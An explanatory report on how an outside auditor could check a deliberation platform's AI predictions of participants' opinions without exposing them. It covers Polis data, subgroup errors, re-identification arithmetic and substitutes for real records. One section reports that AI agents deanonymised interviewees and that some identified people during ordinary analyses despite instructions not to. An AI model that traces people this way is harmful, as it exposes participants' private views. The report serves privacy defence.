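# Auditing predictions of what participants think on deliberation platforms without exposing their opinions

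## What does an auditor need to compare, and why is it sensitive?

A deliberation platform lets hundreds or thousands of people work on a public question online without meeting. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and software uses the votes to show where they agree and disagree. The best-known platform is Polis, which public bodies in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands and elsewhere have used. The United Nations has used a related system, Remesh, for peacebuilding (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025, *Generative Social Choice*).

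Some newer systems also use a language model to predict how each participant would respond to statements they never saw. The operator is the organisation that runs the platform and holds its data. The auditor is an outside party that checks whether the operator's predictions are right and is not meant to learn any individual's opinions. That condition makes the audit hard, because the only direct way to test a predicted opinion is to compare it with the real one. No one appears to have published an audit of a deliberation platform that meets the condition, so the evidence on how to do one comes mostly from neighbouring fields such as opinion surveys, online advertising and social media research.

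### The vote table

On Polis, participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of up to 140 characters, and can leave at any point. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the vote records of 119 Polis conversations. The medians were 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes. A table for a conversation of that size, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, has about 42,500 cells, and three quarters of them are empty.

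An auditor who wants to treat the filled cells as the truth should first drop the votes that Polis fills in automatically. Polis records every author as agreeing with their own statement, although the author never cast that vote. Gelauff estimated authors' likely views of their own statements from their other votes and found that, in 18.5 per cent of the 6,980 cases with enough data, the estimate pointed towards disagreement.

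Polis also shows some statements more than others, using a formula that favours those that draw agreement. At ten votes each and with all else equal, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone disagreed with. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. Where the weighting was on, the votes available for checking come disproportionately from popular statements, which are easy to predict. Only 17 per cent of the votes on participants' own statements in Gelauff's collection are disagreements, so a model that never predicted disagreement could get a respectable score while getting every disagreement wrong.

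### Why a model predicts the missing votes

Deliberation platforms exist partly to collect new statements, and a new statement starts with no votes. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) treats it as a defining feature that participants are supposed to add their own ideas, although organisers may supply some initial ones. Language models can add still more statements without votes by drafting ones that no participant wrote.

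Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed using a model in this way to produce a slate, a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion in proportion. Choosing among drafts requires knowing how participants would rate each one, but nobody can call all the participants back to rate every draft. The process therefore sends a model the query DISC(i, α), where i is a participant and α is a statement. The model receives what i wrote in free text, i's ratings of some other statements, and α. It returns a predicted rating, which the process uses in place of uᵢ(α), the rating i would really give.

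Prediction errors can affect whose views shape the slate. Suppose there are 100 participants and the slate has room for five statements. The process drafts a statement, ranks the participants by their predicted rating of it, and assigns the top 20 to it. It then removes those 20 from the pool, because it counts them as represented, and starts again with the other 80. If the model wrongly predicts that someone likes the draft, the process can remove that person and ignore their views when drafting later statements.

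### How accurate the predictions have been

Fish and colleagues tested the query on people whose answers they already had. In November 2023 they surveyed 100 US residents about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Each participant answered four questions in free text and rated six example statements on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "perfectly". The researchers withheld one rating, gave a version of GPT-4 the free text and the other five ratings, and asked it for the missing one. Doing this for every participant and statement gave 600 comparisons between a prediction and a held-out response, meaning a real response kept from the model so that its prediction can be checked against it. Predictions typically landed within one step of the real rating. They also bunched towards the middle, so that strong views came out milder than they were. (A separate survey, in which new participants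 rated the finished slate, did not test predictions about individuals.)

A later version of the paper repeats the test with GPT-4o on abortion, using 500 comparisons and a seven-point scale. The average error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the model's predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 83.3 per cent for pairs about the same statement, so the model was not only distinguishing popular statements from unpopular ones.

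Prediction errors also weaken whatever a platform can promise about its results. Boehmer and colleagues call predictions β-accurate if every one of them lies within β of the true rating:

uᵢ(α) − β ≤ DISC(i, α) ≤ uᵢ(α) + β, for every participant i and every statement α.

With perfect queries, their process guarantees that if a group is large enough to deserve a statement by its share of the participants, and all its members would rate some possible statement at θ or higher, then at least one member is assigned a statement that he or she rates at θ or higher. With β-accurate predictions, the threshold drops to θ − 2β, and lower still if the model is also bad at writing statements. The error counts twice because the process can underestimate a group's support by β and so pass over the statement its members wanted, then overestimate by β how much they like the one they get. On a six-point scale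 with β = 1, if all members of a group would have given some statement a 6, the process guarantees only that at least one of them gets a statement he or she rates 4 or higher. With β = 2, the guaranteed rating falls to 2. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm can guarantee more from predictions of that quality.

Because β bounds the worst prediction error rather than the typical one, an average error of 0.93 does not show that β is 0.93. No sample of held-out responses can establish β. The largest error in the sample shows only that β is at least that large, since errors in the untested cells may be larger.

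Simulations in the same paper suggest that worse predictions hurt the least satisfied participants most. The researchers created artificial populations of 60 participants and raised β from 0 to 1, along with the errors in statement writing. Under their most careful process, participants' average satisfaction with their assigned statement fell only from 4.49 to 4.26, but the tenth percentile fell from 1.51 to 0.98. For real text, including comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, the researchers could not ask the participants, so they scored the slates with a second GPT-4o prompt. Its ratings correlated only weakly with those of the prompt that had built the slates. Both sets of ratings were predictions, and without real responses the researchers could not tell which was more accurate.

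Newer accuracy figures exist, though fewer than one might expect. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis from October 2026, reports that models picked the policy a Brazilian participant preferred 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both options came from the same presidential candidate. These pairs are the interesting ones because party loyalty gives no clue to the answer. But the chapter containing these figures is based on a 2024 article and used models such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, so the figures are also dated.

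*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to current practice. GPT-4.1 read transcripts of 45-minute interviews and predicted each person's support for three workplace policies on a scale from 0 to 100. The interviewees then voted on the policies using a six-point scale. The prediction and the vote fell on the same side of the midpoint 82 per cent of the time. Their correlation was 0.72, and the average error was 17 points. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better.

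The 17-point average error does not include any uniform bias in the predictions. Votes and predictions used different scales, so the researchers fitted a regression line to convert one into the other and measured the remaining error. Fitting the line removes any constant bias, so if the model had overstated everybody's support by 15 points, the average error and the correlation would both have been the same.

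Timing can also mislead an auditor. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the survey records of real people in a 2017 South Korean deliberation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Before any discussion, the share of agents in favour ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across the versions tested, and only one version came within the margin of error of the real panel. The agents also failed to reproduce how the panel's opinions later changed. Deliberation is meant to let people change their minds, so a response from before the discussion may be the wrong one to compare with a prediction of what someone thinks after it.

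### Three columns and ten rows

For each test, the auditor only needs to join the prediction, the held-out response, and the participant's group. The following invented example uses a five-point scale, with eight people in group A and two in group B. The error is the prediction minus the response.

| Row | Prediction | Held-out response | Group | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | A | 0 |
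| 2 | 4 | 5 | A | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | A | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | A | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | A | +1 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | A | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | A | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | B | +3 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | B | +2 |

Ignoring signs, the errors add up to 7 steps, so the average error is 0.7 of a step, and eight of the ten predictions are within one step. These figures look good enough for an operator to publish. But the average error is 0.25 of a step in group A and 2.5 steps in group B. This is an example of subgroup error, which is a higher or one-sided rate of wrong predictions for one group of participants.

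The signs of the errors matter too. In group A they cancel, so the model is as likely to predict too high as too low. In group B both errors are positive, and the model predicts that two people who dislike the statement support it. A process like that of Fish and colleagues could then assign them to that statement and not search for a better one. Shifting every participant's predicted rating by one step would do no harm there, since the process uses only the order of the ratings, but shifting the ratings of one group changes that order.

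The overall figure is an average weighted by group size, so small groups barely affect it. If 95 per cent of participants have an average error of 0.5 and the other 5 per cent have an average error of 2.5, the overall error is 0.6. Likewise, the 82 per cent accuracy in Fulay and colleagues' study could include a tenth of participants for whom the model did no better than a coin toss, provided it was right about 86 per cent of the time for everyone else. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an auditor could not rule it out from the average alone.

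Models have predicted some groups less accurately than others. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that a model predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive groups best and those of groups at the edges of the political spectrum worst. The direction of the errors also differed. For the conservative ECR group, the model erred towards support for proposals to protect nature and cut emissions, while for the nationalist ID group its errors on ecological proposals leaned more towards opposition. If an auditor pooled the two groups, some of these errors would cancel out. The model also correctly predicted fewer than one in ten abstentions, the nearest thing to a "pass" on Polis. In survey data, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that predictions were poor for rare and idiosyncratic answers,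 which risks misrepresenting minority opinion.

The shift towards the middle that Fish and colleagues observed can produce the same result without any bias against a particular group. If the model moves every strong view one step inwards, the errors at the two ends of the scale offset each other overall, but the errors for a minority concentrated at one end all go in the same direction.

The auditor also needs a source for the group column. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups by their votes, and 85 of the 114 exports for which Gelauff had a figure showed exactly two, so a minority of 5 per cent will often not get a group of its own. The groups also depend on the order in which the software processed the votes. When Gelauff recomputed them from the final table, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The auditor could instead use what participants report about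 themselves, such as age, religion or party. This gives meaningful groups, but it makes each row reveal more about the participant.

### Who could be harmed, and by whom

The held-out response is sensitive because a rating on abortion or immigration reveals a person's political or moral views, and people may give it on the understanding that only the platform will see it. The prediction needs almost as much protection. If a model is right about four times in five, a leaked list of its predictions exposes the opinions of most people on it and misrepresents the rest. Members of the European Parliament cast recorded votes in public, so researchers can publish a breakdown of errors for every political group. Fish and colleagues could publish their survey participants' full responses. An operator running a live conversation about local policing is not free to publish such details about its participants.

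Four parties have a stake in the audit: the participants, the operator, the auditor, and outsiders who read the published results. The company that supplies the model is often a fifth, because a query such as DISC(i, α) may send it a participant's own words.

One danger is exposure, where the auditor or an outsider learns what particular people think. Deleting names does not prevent this, because a person's pattern of votes can be enough to link a nameless record back to them, which is called re-identification.

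The other danger is deception by the operator, who wants a good score and controls everything the auditor sees. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, participants saw a crowd of other participants, each placed according to predicted support for a policy. The researchers had deliberately selected the profiles so that the crowd leaned against whatever the viewer believed. Participants who saw the display still reported trusting the outcome more than those who did not, by 0.71 standard deviations. One participant doubted the percentages but felt reassured after hearing a recording of their own interview. The profiles were genuine, but nothing on the screen could have revealed that the selection was not neutral. An operator could similarly mislead an auditor without forging any data, by handing over real rows and leaving out the ones the model got wrong.

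The obvious way to prevent deception is to let the auditor inspect everything, but that would expose participants' opinions. The obvious way to avoid this exposure is to let the auditor inspect nothing, which would leave any deception undetected.

### Protecting the calculation and protecting the result

Technical protections against exposure either control who can see the rows while the calculation runs or limit what people can work out from the published result.

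The ten-row table shows why doing only one of them is not enough. Suppose the operator keeps every row secret and publishes only the average error in group B, +2.5, and the group's size, two members. The participant in row 9 knows that the model predicted a 4 for her and that she answered 1, so her error is +3 and the other member's must be +2. If the platform displays predictions to participants, as Fulay and colleagues' does, she can look up the other member's prediction, which is 4, and subtract the error to learn that this person answered 2.

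A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It could have calculated the +2.5 without anybody seeing a row, but the published figure would have leaked the same information. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the distribution of published results, usually by adding random noise. The participant in row 9 could then no longer work out an exact answer by subtraction. But an analyst who calculates the figure could still read the whole table, and neither measure stops an operator from entering false rows.

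## How can opinions be traced to people once names are removed?

Polis replaces names with numbers. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, a documentation page from the nonprofit behind Polis, describes the files that an operator can download from a conversation. One is a vote table with a numbered row for each participant. Another lists the text of every statement and its author's participant number, which is the same number used in the vote table.

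Anyone who recognises the author of one statement can read that person's whole voting record. Suppose participant 42 in a conversation about a town's future wrote, "Lorries keep mounting the kerb outside my bakery." The neighbours know whose bakery it is, so they can look up row 42 and see how the baker voted on policing, migrant housing and the mayor, although the baker only meant to speak publicly about lorries.

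In Gelauff's collection of Polis conversations, 15.8 per cent of participants wrote at least one statement, so roughly one participant in six could be traced this way. Moderation does not prevent this, because a rejected statement stays in the exported table with its author's number. Organisers rejected about 45 per cent of the statements that participants submitted. If a moderator blocks a statement because it gives away who wrote it, other participants can't see it, but readers of the file still can. Once an organiser creates a public report, anyone who finds its address can download the data, which is how Gelauff collected 271 conversations.

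An auditor doesn't need the author column, so an operator could delete it before sharing the data. But Polis also exports a log with the time of every vote. The median conversation ran for 11 days, with about 30 participants a day, and a typical first visit lasted four minutes. Someone who saw a colleague take part at lunch on Tuesday would therefore find few participants whose votes matched that time.

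The operator can also link the numbers to people more easily than outsiders can. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*, Polis recognises returning participants with a cookie, can ask them to log in through a social media account, and lets an organiser attach an outside identifier that links votes to existing records such as age and gender. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, describes participation as "based on anonymity" in its *Privacy Policy Concerning the Polis Service*. The policy also says that the platform collects IP addresses to limit repeat participation, and that an IP address cannot be directly linked to a participant.

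Other voting software avoids the problem by never creating a row of votes for each participant. Loomio's *Detached anonymous voting* (2026) describes polls that store votes separately from the list of voters, with no shared identifier, and leave individual voting patterns out of exports. This protects voters well, but it would make the audit impossible because auditors could not match a prediction about a participant to that participant's real response.

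### How many votes single a person out

Participants who never write a statement can still be recognisable from their votes. Suppose an outsider knows how someone voted on ten statements, and any other participant has a probability of 0.4 of having voted the same way on each. If the votes are independent, the expected number of other participants who match all ten by chance is

N × pᵐ = 5,000 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.5,

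where N is the number of participants, p the probability of a match on one vote, and m the number of known votes. There is then about a 59 per cent chance that nobody else matches, in which case the one row that fits must be the right one.

A match probability of 0.4 is realistic for a moderately divisive statement. If 55 per cent agree, 30 per cent disagree and 15 per cent pass, two random voters give the same response with probability 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² ≈ 0.42. Votes on more popular statements are less useful for identifying people. With a split of 75, 15 and 10 per cent, the probability rises to about 0.6, and ten known votes leave around 28 chance matches instead of 0.5.

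Dissenting votes reveal much more. If only 15 per cent of participants disagreed with each of five statements, someone who disagreed with all five would have, on average, about 0.4 chance matches among 5,000 participants (5,000 × 0.15⁵). People with unusual opinions are therefore the easiest to trace, and predictions about them are the ones an auditor most needs to check.

A large crowd offers limited protection, because at p = 0.4 each extra known vote removes 60 per cent of the remaining candidates. In Gelauff's median conversation of 332 people, seven known votes leave an average of about 0.5 other people who match by chance. Reaching the same level in the largest conversation, which had more than 33,000 people, takes twelve known votes. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session.

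These figures are too low because real votes are correlated. Someone who supports one cycle lane probably supports the next, so the second vote adds little information. Suppose the 5,000 participants form two equal camps, and two people match on a vote with probability 0.6 if they are in the same camp and 0.2 otherwise. The average is still 0.4, but the expected number of chance matches on ten known votes is now 2,500 × 0.6¹⁰ + 2,500 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 15. Polis depends on such correlations to find its opinion groups, so an operator should not present the simple formula's results as estimates for a real conversation.

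Fifteen matches may not protect the target either. If all 15 participants voted against a migrant shelter, the outsider learns that she did too, without knowing which row is hers.

Missing votes make the target easier to identify if the outsider knows which statements she voted on, and harder otherwise. In open-ended conversations, where organisers let in many new statements, Gelauff estimates that the median participant voted on only 15 per cent of the statements available. If the outsider knows which statements the target voted on and how she voted, another participant matches on one of them only by having voted on it the same way. The probability of a match therefore falls to 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, and four known votes leave fewer than 0.1 chance matches. (The true figure would be higher, because Polis shows some statements to far more people than others.) An outsider who knows ten of her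 opinions from years of conversation, but not which statements she saw, cannot rule out a row because of its blanks. Each row then has a probability of 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91 of being compatible with any one opinion, so about 1,950 of the 5,000 rows remain.

Tracing a row of votes to a person also depends on whether the outsider knows that the target took part. *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research* (2014) distinguishes between being unique in a sample and being unique in the population. A row may be unique in the table even though dozens of people who never joined the conversation would have voted the same way. An outsider without a list of participants cannot tell whether the row belongs to the target or to someone else with the same views. That uncertainty may be small in a town where people share the link with their neighbours and discuss the conversation afterwards.

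Some Polis statements are about personal facts, such as "I am over 50" and "I live in the city", so votes on them further narrow down who a participant could be. The Proportionality Press, a website that republishes Polis data, removed such statements because they don't show what participants think, but the original tables include them as columns alongside the opinions.

### From film ratings to AI agents

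The best-known demonstration that preferences can identify people used film ratings. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) found that eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 per cent.

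For these tests, the researchers took the "known" ratings from the Netflix records themselves. They also compared the records with a few dozen public profiles on the film website IMDb and found two very strong matches, but could not confirm them independently. One matched record included ratings of political documentaries, from which the researchers inferred the subscriber's politics. They would not need to infer opinions from a Polis record, because it already contains them.

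The Netflix percentages do not apply directly to Polis. Netflix offered thousands of films, so just rating an obscure one revealed a lot about a subscriber, whereas the median Polis conversation has 128 statements and three possible responses to each. But a Polis participant is usually one of a few hundred people, which makes them easier to single out than a Netflix subscriber among hundreds of thousands.

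*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a crowd closer to that size, with samples of 1,000 Netflix records. AI agents received a few ratings from one record, with errors added to the stars and dates, and had to find that record. Given two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 picked the right record 79 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the 2008 method. With eight ratings, both were right 98 to 99 per cent of the time. An agent running Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method with two ratings, but both models are now more than a year old. The agents worked from general instructions in plain language, while the older method needed a specialist to design and tune it, so an operator can no longer assume that only experts could trace its participants.

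### What interviews give away

Some platforms hold much richer material than votes. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the model made its predictions from 45-minute interviews. The closest evidence on tracing such interviews to people comes from transcripts made with Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses Claude to interview people. In December 2025, Anthropic redacted some details and published 1,250 transcripts about how professionals use AI, 125 of them from scientists.

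Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who discussed published work in interviews and used a language model with web search to link six of them to specific publications. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. The others narrowed the interviewee's identity to a list of co-authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents.

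Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 scientists from the same release. Their agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, a precision of 82 per cent. It refused or offered no name for the other 22. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real interviewees, so the researchers checked the matches by hand and say they cannot fully verify the accuracy. They could check matches more reliably in a separate test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the direct identifiers, the agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly. People who publish such a link are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

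The rate of nine in 33 also doesn't apply to the average interviewee, because the researchers chose scientists who had talked about their past research. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 transcripts and found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that held up over repeated runs, again without a list of real names to check against. The rate was higher among scientists, who leave a searchable trail of publications. Most residents who comment on a bus route leave no such trail, but a councillor or a well-known campaigner might.

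Anthropic did not accept that the release had broken a promise. It replied to Li that participants had consented to publication of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* also reports a spokesperson saying that none of the responses were attributed to individuals. Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. An operator whose participants agreed only to join a deliberation could not defend a release by saying, as Anthropic did, that they had consented to publication.

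More thorough redaction makes interviews harder to trace but also removes useful information. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested redaction on 53 interviews from the release that an agent had already traced. After standard software removed names and similar details, agents still traced between 26 and 40 of them, depending on the model. After a language model rewrote the revealing passages, agents traced at most seven, but the rewritten transcripts kept only about three quarters of the information that the researchers wanted to preserve. An auditor could not fairly rerun the operator's model on such a transcript, because the missing information might include what the original prediction relied on.

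Wen and Li reached a similar result with invented interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. After software had masked the names, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of 143 sampled transcripts. This shows the weakness of masking but doesn't measure the risk to the public, because the sample contained only transcripts that at least one model had already traced, and the people behind them had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. Polis statements are short and contain far fewer clues than an interview.

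Auditors could also trace people by accident if they analyse the data with AI agents. In a set of constructed cases, Ko and colleagues gave agents an anonymous file and a second source with names, and asked for an ordinary analysis without asking them to identify anyone. An agent running Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Instructions not to identify anyone are only partly effective. When Wen and Li gave models such instructions, many withheld the name, but in 37 per cent of those cases the model had already retrieved it in a web search, so it would be in the auditor's logs. Turning off web access reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because three models could name 15 to 28 per cent of Wen and Li's subjects from what they had learned in training.

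### Averages that differ by one person

In the ten-row example, a participant used her own answer to work out someone else's from a published average. An outsider can do the same with two averages over groups that differ by one person. If a group of n people has an average response of A, and the same group without one member has an average of B, the missing person's response is

n × A − (n − 1) × B.

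Suppose 20 members of a tenants' association rate a statement about rent control on a five-point scale, and the operator reports an average of 3.50. One member then withdraws her data, and the operator reports an updated average of 3.63 for the remaining 19. The ratings added up to 20 × 3.50 = 70 before she withdrew and 19 × 3.63 ≈ 69 afterward, so anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that she gave the statement a 1.

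An auditor could cause the same leak by accident, for example by requesting the average error for all renters and then for renters who joined before Friday. If only one renter joined later, the two averages reveal that person's error, and combining it with the prediction gives their real response.

A minimum group size does not prevent this. An operator who refuses to answer questions about fewer than ten people would still release both of the tenants' averages, since the groups have 20 and 19 members. Rounding gives some protection. If the operator had published 3.5 and 3.6, a reader could tell that the woman's rating was below 4, but not exactly what it was. Averages over other overlapping groups could still narrow down her rating. Random noise is a more reliable defence because the protection it gives can be calculated.

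Running totals can reveal individual votes in the same way. If a statement has 41 agreements in the morning and 42 at noon, a reader who knows that only one person voted in between can tell that that person agreed. Loomio's anonymous polls avoid this by hiding all results until voting closes.

### Opinions that nobody gave

An audit file adds the operator's predictions, which the Polis export lacks. In the median conversation, a participant votes on about 30 of 128 statements. If the operator predicts the participant's votes on the rest and hands over the complete table, each row gains nearly 100 estimated opinions. Some participants will have left those statements blank because they ran out of time, and others because they did not want to say what they thought.

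Such estimates do not require a language model. Gelauff estimated authors' views on their own statements using only the correlations between votes in the public exports. He reported totals, but the calculation produced a separate estimate for each statement. Anyone who reads a published table of votes can therefore estimate many of the votes missing from it.

A prediction linked to a participant is personal information even when it is wrong. A leaked file might list a teacher as probably opposed to a new mosque when she supports it. Her colleagues would not know that the prediction was wrong, and she could correct them only by revealing an opinion she had kept private.

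Precise predictions can also make a row easier to recognise. Two participants often cast the same vote, but if a model predicts support from 0 to 100 and its predictions are spread evenly, two participants get the same prediction only about once in 100 times. Three such predictions would then single out almost anyone among 5,000 people. An outsider would need to have seen the target's predictions, which is unlikely unless the platform displays them, as Fulay and colleagues' platform did. Rounding predictions to the voting scale removes most of this risk.

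Much of the material that makes people traceable is unnecessary for checking the predictions. The only responses the auditor needs are the held-out ones, so the operator can leave the others out of the file, along with the statements' authors, the times of the votes and the interviews. If the operator also removes the participant numbers, each line contains a single response, and nobody can combine the lines into a person's voting record. But the auditor then cannot tell whether ten wrong predictions in a small group concern ten people or one, and only errors about ten different people would be good evidence that the model predicts the group's opinions poorly.

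## Can the audit be done without the original participants' records?

An operator could keep the participants' records private and offer the auditor a substitute. The auditor could survey new people, use the records of participants who volunteer them, ask participants to check the predictions about themselves, or work with model-generated synthetic records. With any of these, the auditor can answer some questions about the system but can't measure how often the predictions were wrong across all participants.

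### Asking new people

Fish and colleagues tried this after their process turned 100 survey participants' answers about chatbots into a slate of five statements. They recruited another 100 US residents, a sample that mirrored the population by age, sex and race, and asked them to rate the five statements. They then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the total of people's ratings for their assigned statements was as high as possible. Of the 100, 75 said their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

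This is good evidence that the slate suited the public, and nobody had to open the first group's records to get it. But it doesn't test the model's predictions, because they were only about the first 100 people, not the second 100.

A slate can satisfy a new sample even when every prediction behind it is wrong. Suppose half the participants like only statement X, the other half like only statement Y, and the model predicts the reverse for everyone. The process then assigns every participant the statement they dislike. Both statements still reach the slate, so a new sample is completely satisfied when its members are assigned statements by their own ratings.

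Broadly popular statements can also score well without accurate predictions. Four of the five statements stressed privacy. The first 100 participants had rated an example statement that GPT-4 wrote without seeing anyone's answers, which said that users should always be able to opt out of personalisation, and 49 of them said it captured their opinion perfectly. (The two surveys' ratings are not directly comparable, because the first group had already spent time writing about the subject.)

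A sample of 100 also provides little information about small groups. It would include about five members of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. If only 55 per cent of that group felt represented, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all five said they did (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Larger surveys help by including more people from small minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected opinions on ten questions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 participants judge summaries of them. If the judges were spread evenly over the questions, about 22 on each question would belong to a 5 per cent minority.

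The auditor could also put new people through the whole process, collect their text and some of their ratings, and have the operator's model predict the rest. That would test the model on real people, but not on the original participants.

### Using volunteers' records

The operator could ask participants at the start whether an auditor may see their records. The auditor could then compare predictions with real responses for everyone who agrees. But people who agree may be easier to predict than people who decline.

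In this invented example, a fifth of the participants are cautious about their data:

| | Participants | Predictions that are wrong | Share who agree | Panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 200 | 40% | 10% | 20 |
| Others | 800 | 15% | 50% | 400 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20% | 42% | 420 |

The error rate in the panel is (20 × 0.40 + 400 × 0.15) / 420, or about 16 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. In general,

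panel error − true error = Cov(a, e) / ā,

where a is a participant's probability of agreeing, e is the probability that a prediction about that participant is wrong, and ā is the average of a. The covariance, Cov(a, e), measures how far a and e rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, the bias is zero. If people who are harder to predict agree less often, the panel makes the model look too good, and recruiting more members in the same way won't fix it.

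Differences between groups can shrink too. Suppose 25 of the cautious people belong to a minority of 50. The true error rate is about 8 points higher in the minority than among everyone else, but the gap in the panel is only 3 points and is based on about 15 people. Weighting the panel to match the size of each group would not restore the gap, because the missing people are the cautious ones within each group.

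Some evidence supports both halves of this worry. In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (2024), about 13 per cent of respondents would not donate medical data at all, and some cited earlier leaks. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reviews studies of people donating their social media data, in which those who trusted researchers were more willing to donate and more likely to complete the donation. Donation rates also differed between platforms, so an operator can't assume another platform's rate will apply to its own.

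Some people are easier to predict than others. In a survey published in 2019, Pew Research Center asked Facebook users about the interest categories the site had listed for them. Three quarters of those with at least 21 categories called them accurate, compared with 58 per cent of those with fewer than ten. Users with few categories may use Facebook less, but cautious people also leave less data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

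None of these studies measured willingness and predictability in the same people, so the size of the bias on a deliberation platform is unknown. The bias could even make the model look worse than it is, if people with strong political views are both keen to join a panel and hard to predict. Without assumptions about the people who declined, the 420 records in the example show only that the overall error rate is between 7 and 65 per cent.

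### Letting participants check the predictions

Participants could check the predictions about themselves and report mistakes. Pew Research Center in effect ran such a check in the same survey. Among Facebook users whom the site had given a political label, 73 per cent called the label very or somewhat accurate and 27 per cent did not.

Pew asked about one label per person. In the median Polis conversation, a participant would have nearly 100 predictions to check. At five seconds each, that would take about eight minutes, twice as long as a typical first visit. Most people would probably not bother, and an auditor can't treat their silence as agreement. If 200 of 1,000 predictions are wrong and participants report one in 20 of the mistakes, the auditor receives ten reports and would estimate an error rate of 1 per cent instead of 20.

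*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform meant to reduce this burden. AI agents write opinions on their users' behalf, and users can edit or withdraw them. At the time of writing, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each. A weekly email shows each user the action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. But the model compares the action with the platform's stored notes about the user, so it can miss errors already in the notes. The email also picks out likely mistakes, so the share that users correct would not estimate the overall error rate. To estimate that rate, the platform would have to choose opinions at random and require users to respond.

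Seeing a prediction may also change what people think, or what they are prepared to say. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked Swedish voters to rate 12 political statements and secretly altered about seven of each person's answers. When participants explained their altered answers, they corrected only 22 per cent of them, and 92 per cent of participants accepted an overall score that placed them in the opposing political camp. For the earlier *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed two of each participant's answers about moral opinions, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses, then showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 per cent of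 200 swaps.

The effect has limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, and participants were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. All these experiments also relied on deception, whereas people may be more sceptical of something they know is a model's guess. On the other hand, the Swedish voters had given their real answers only minutes before, while a participant checking a prediction may never have thought about the statement. The detection rates therefore don't carry over to an audit, but participants could still accept plausible mistakes, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

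The remedy is to ask for the person's view first and show the prediction afterwards, if at all. Fulay and colleagues compared their predictions with votes participants had cast before using the display.

Self-checking can also expose participants' opinions, because an auditor who knows a prediction can learn the real answer when a participant reports that the prediction is wrong. It works better as a way to complain, since one person can spot a serious mistake that an average would hide.

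### Using synthetic records

Synthetic records cannot expose participants' answers if the generator has never seen those answers. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) suggests that synthetic records are useful for finding bugs. An auditor could invent 1,000 participants, set the predictions for 50 of them two steps too high, and check that the audit program finds the problem.

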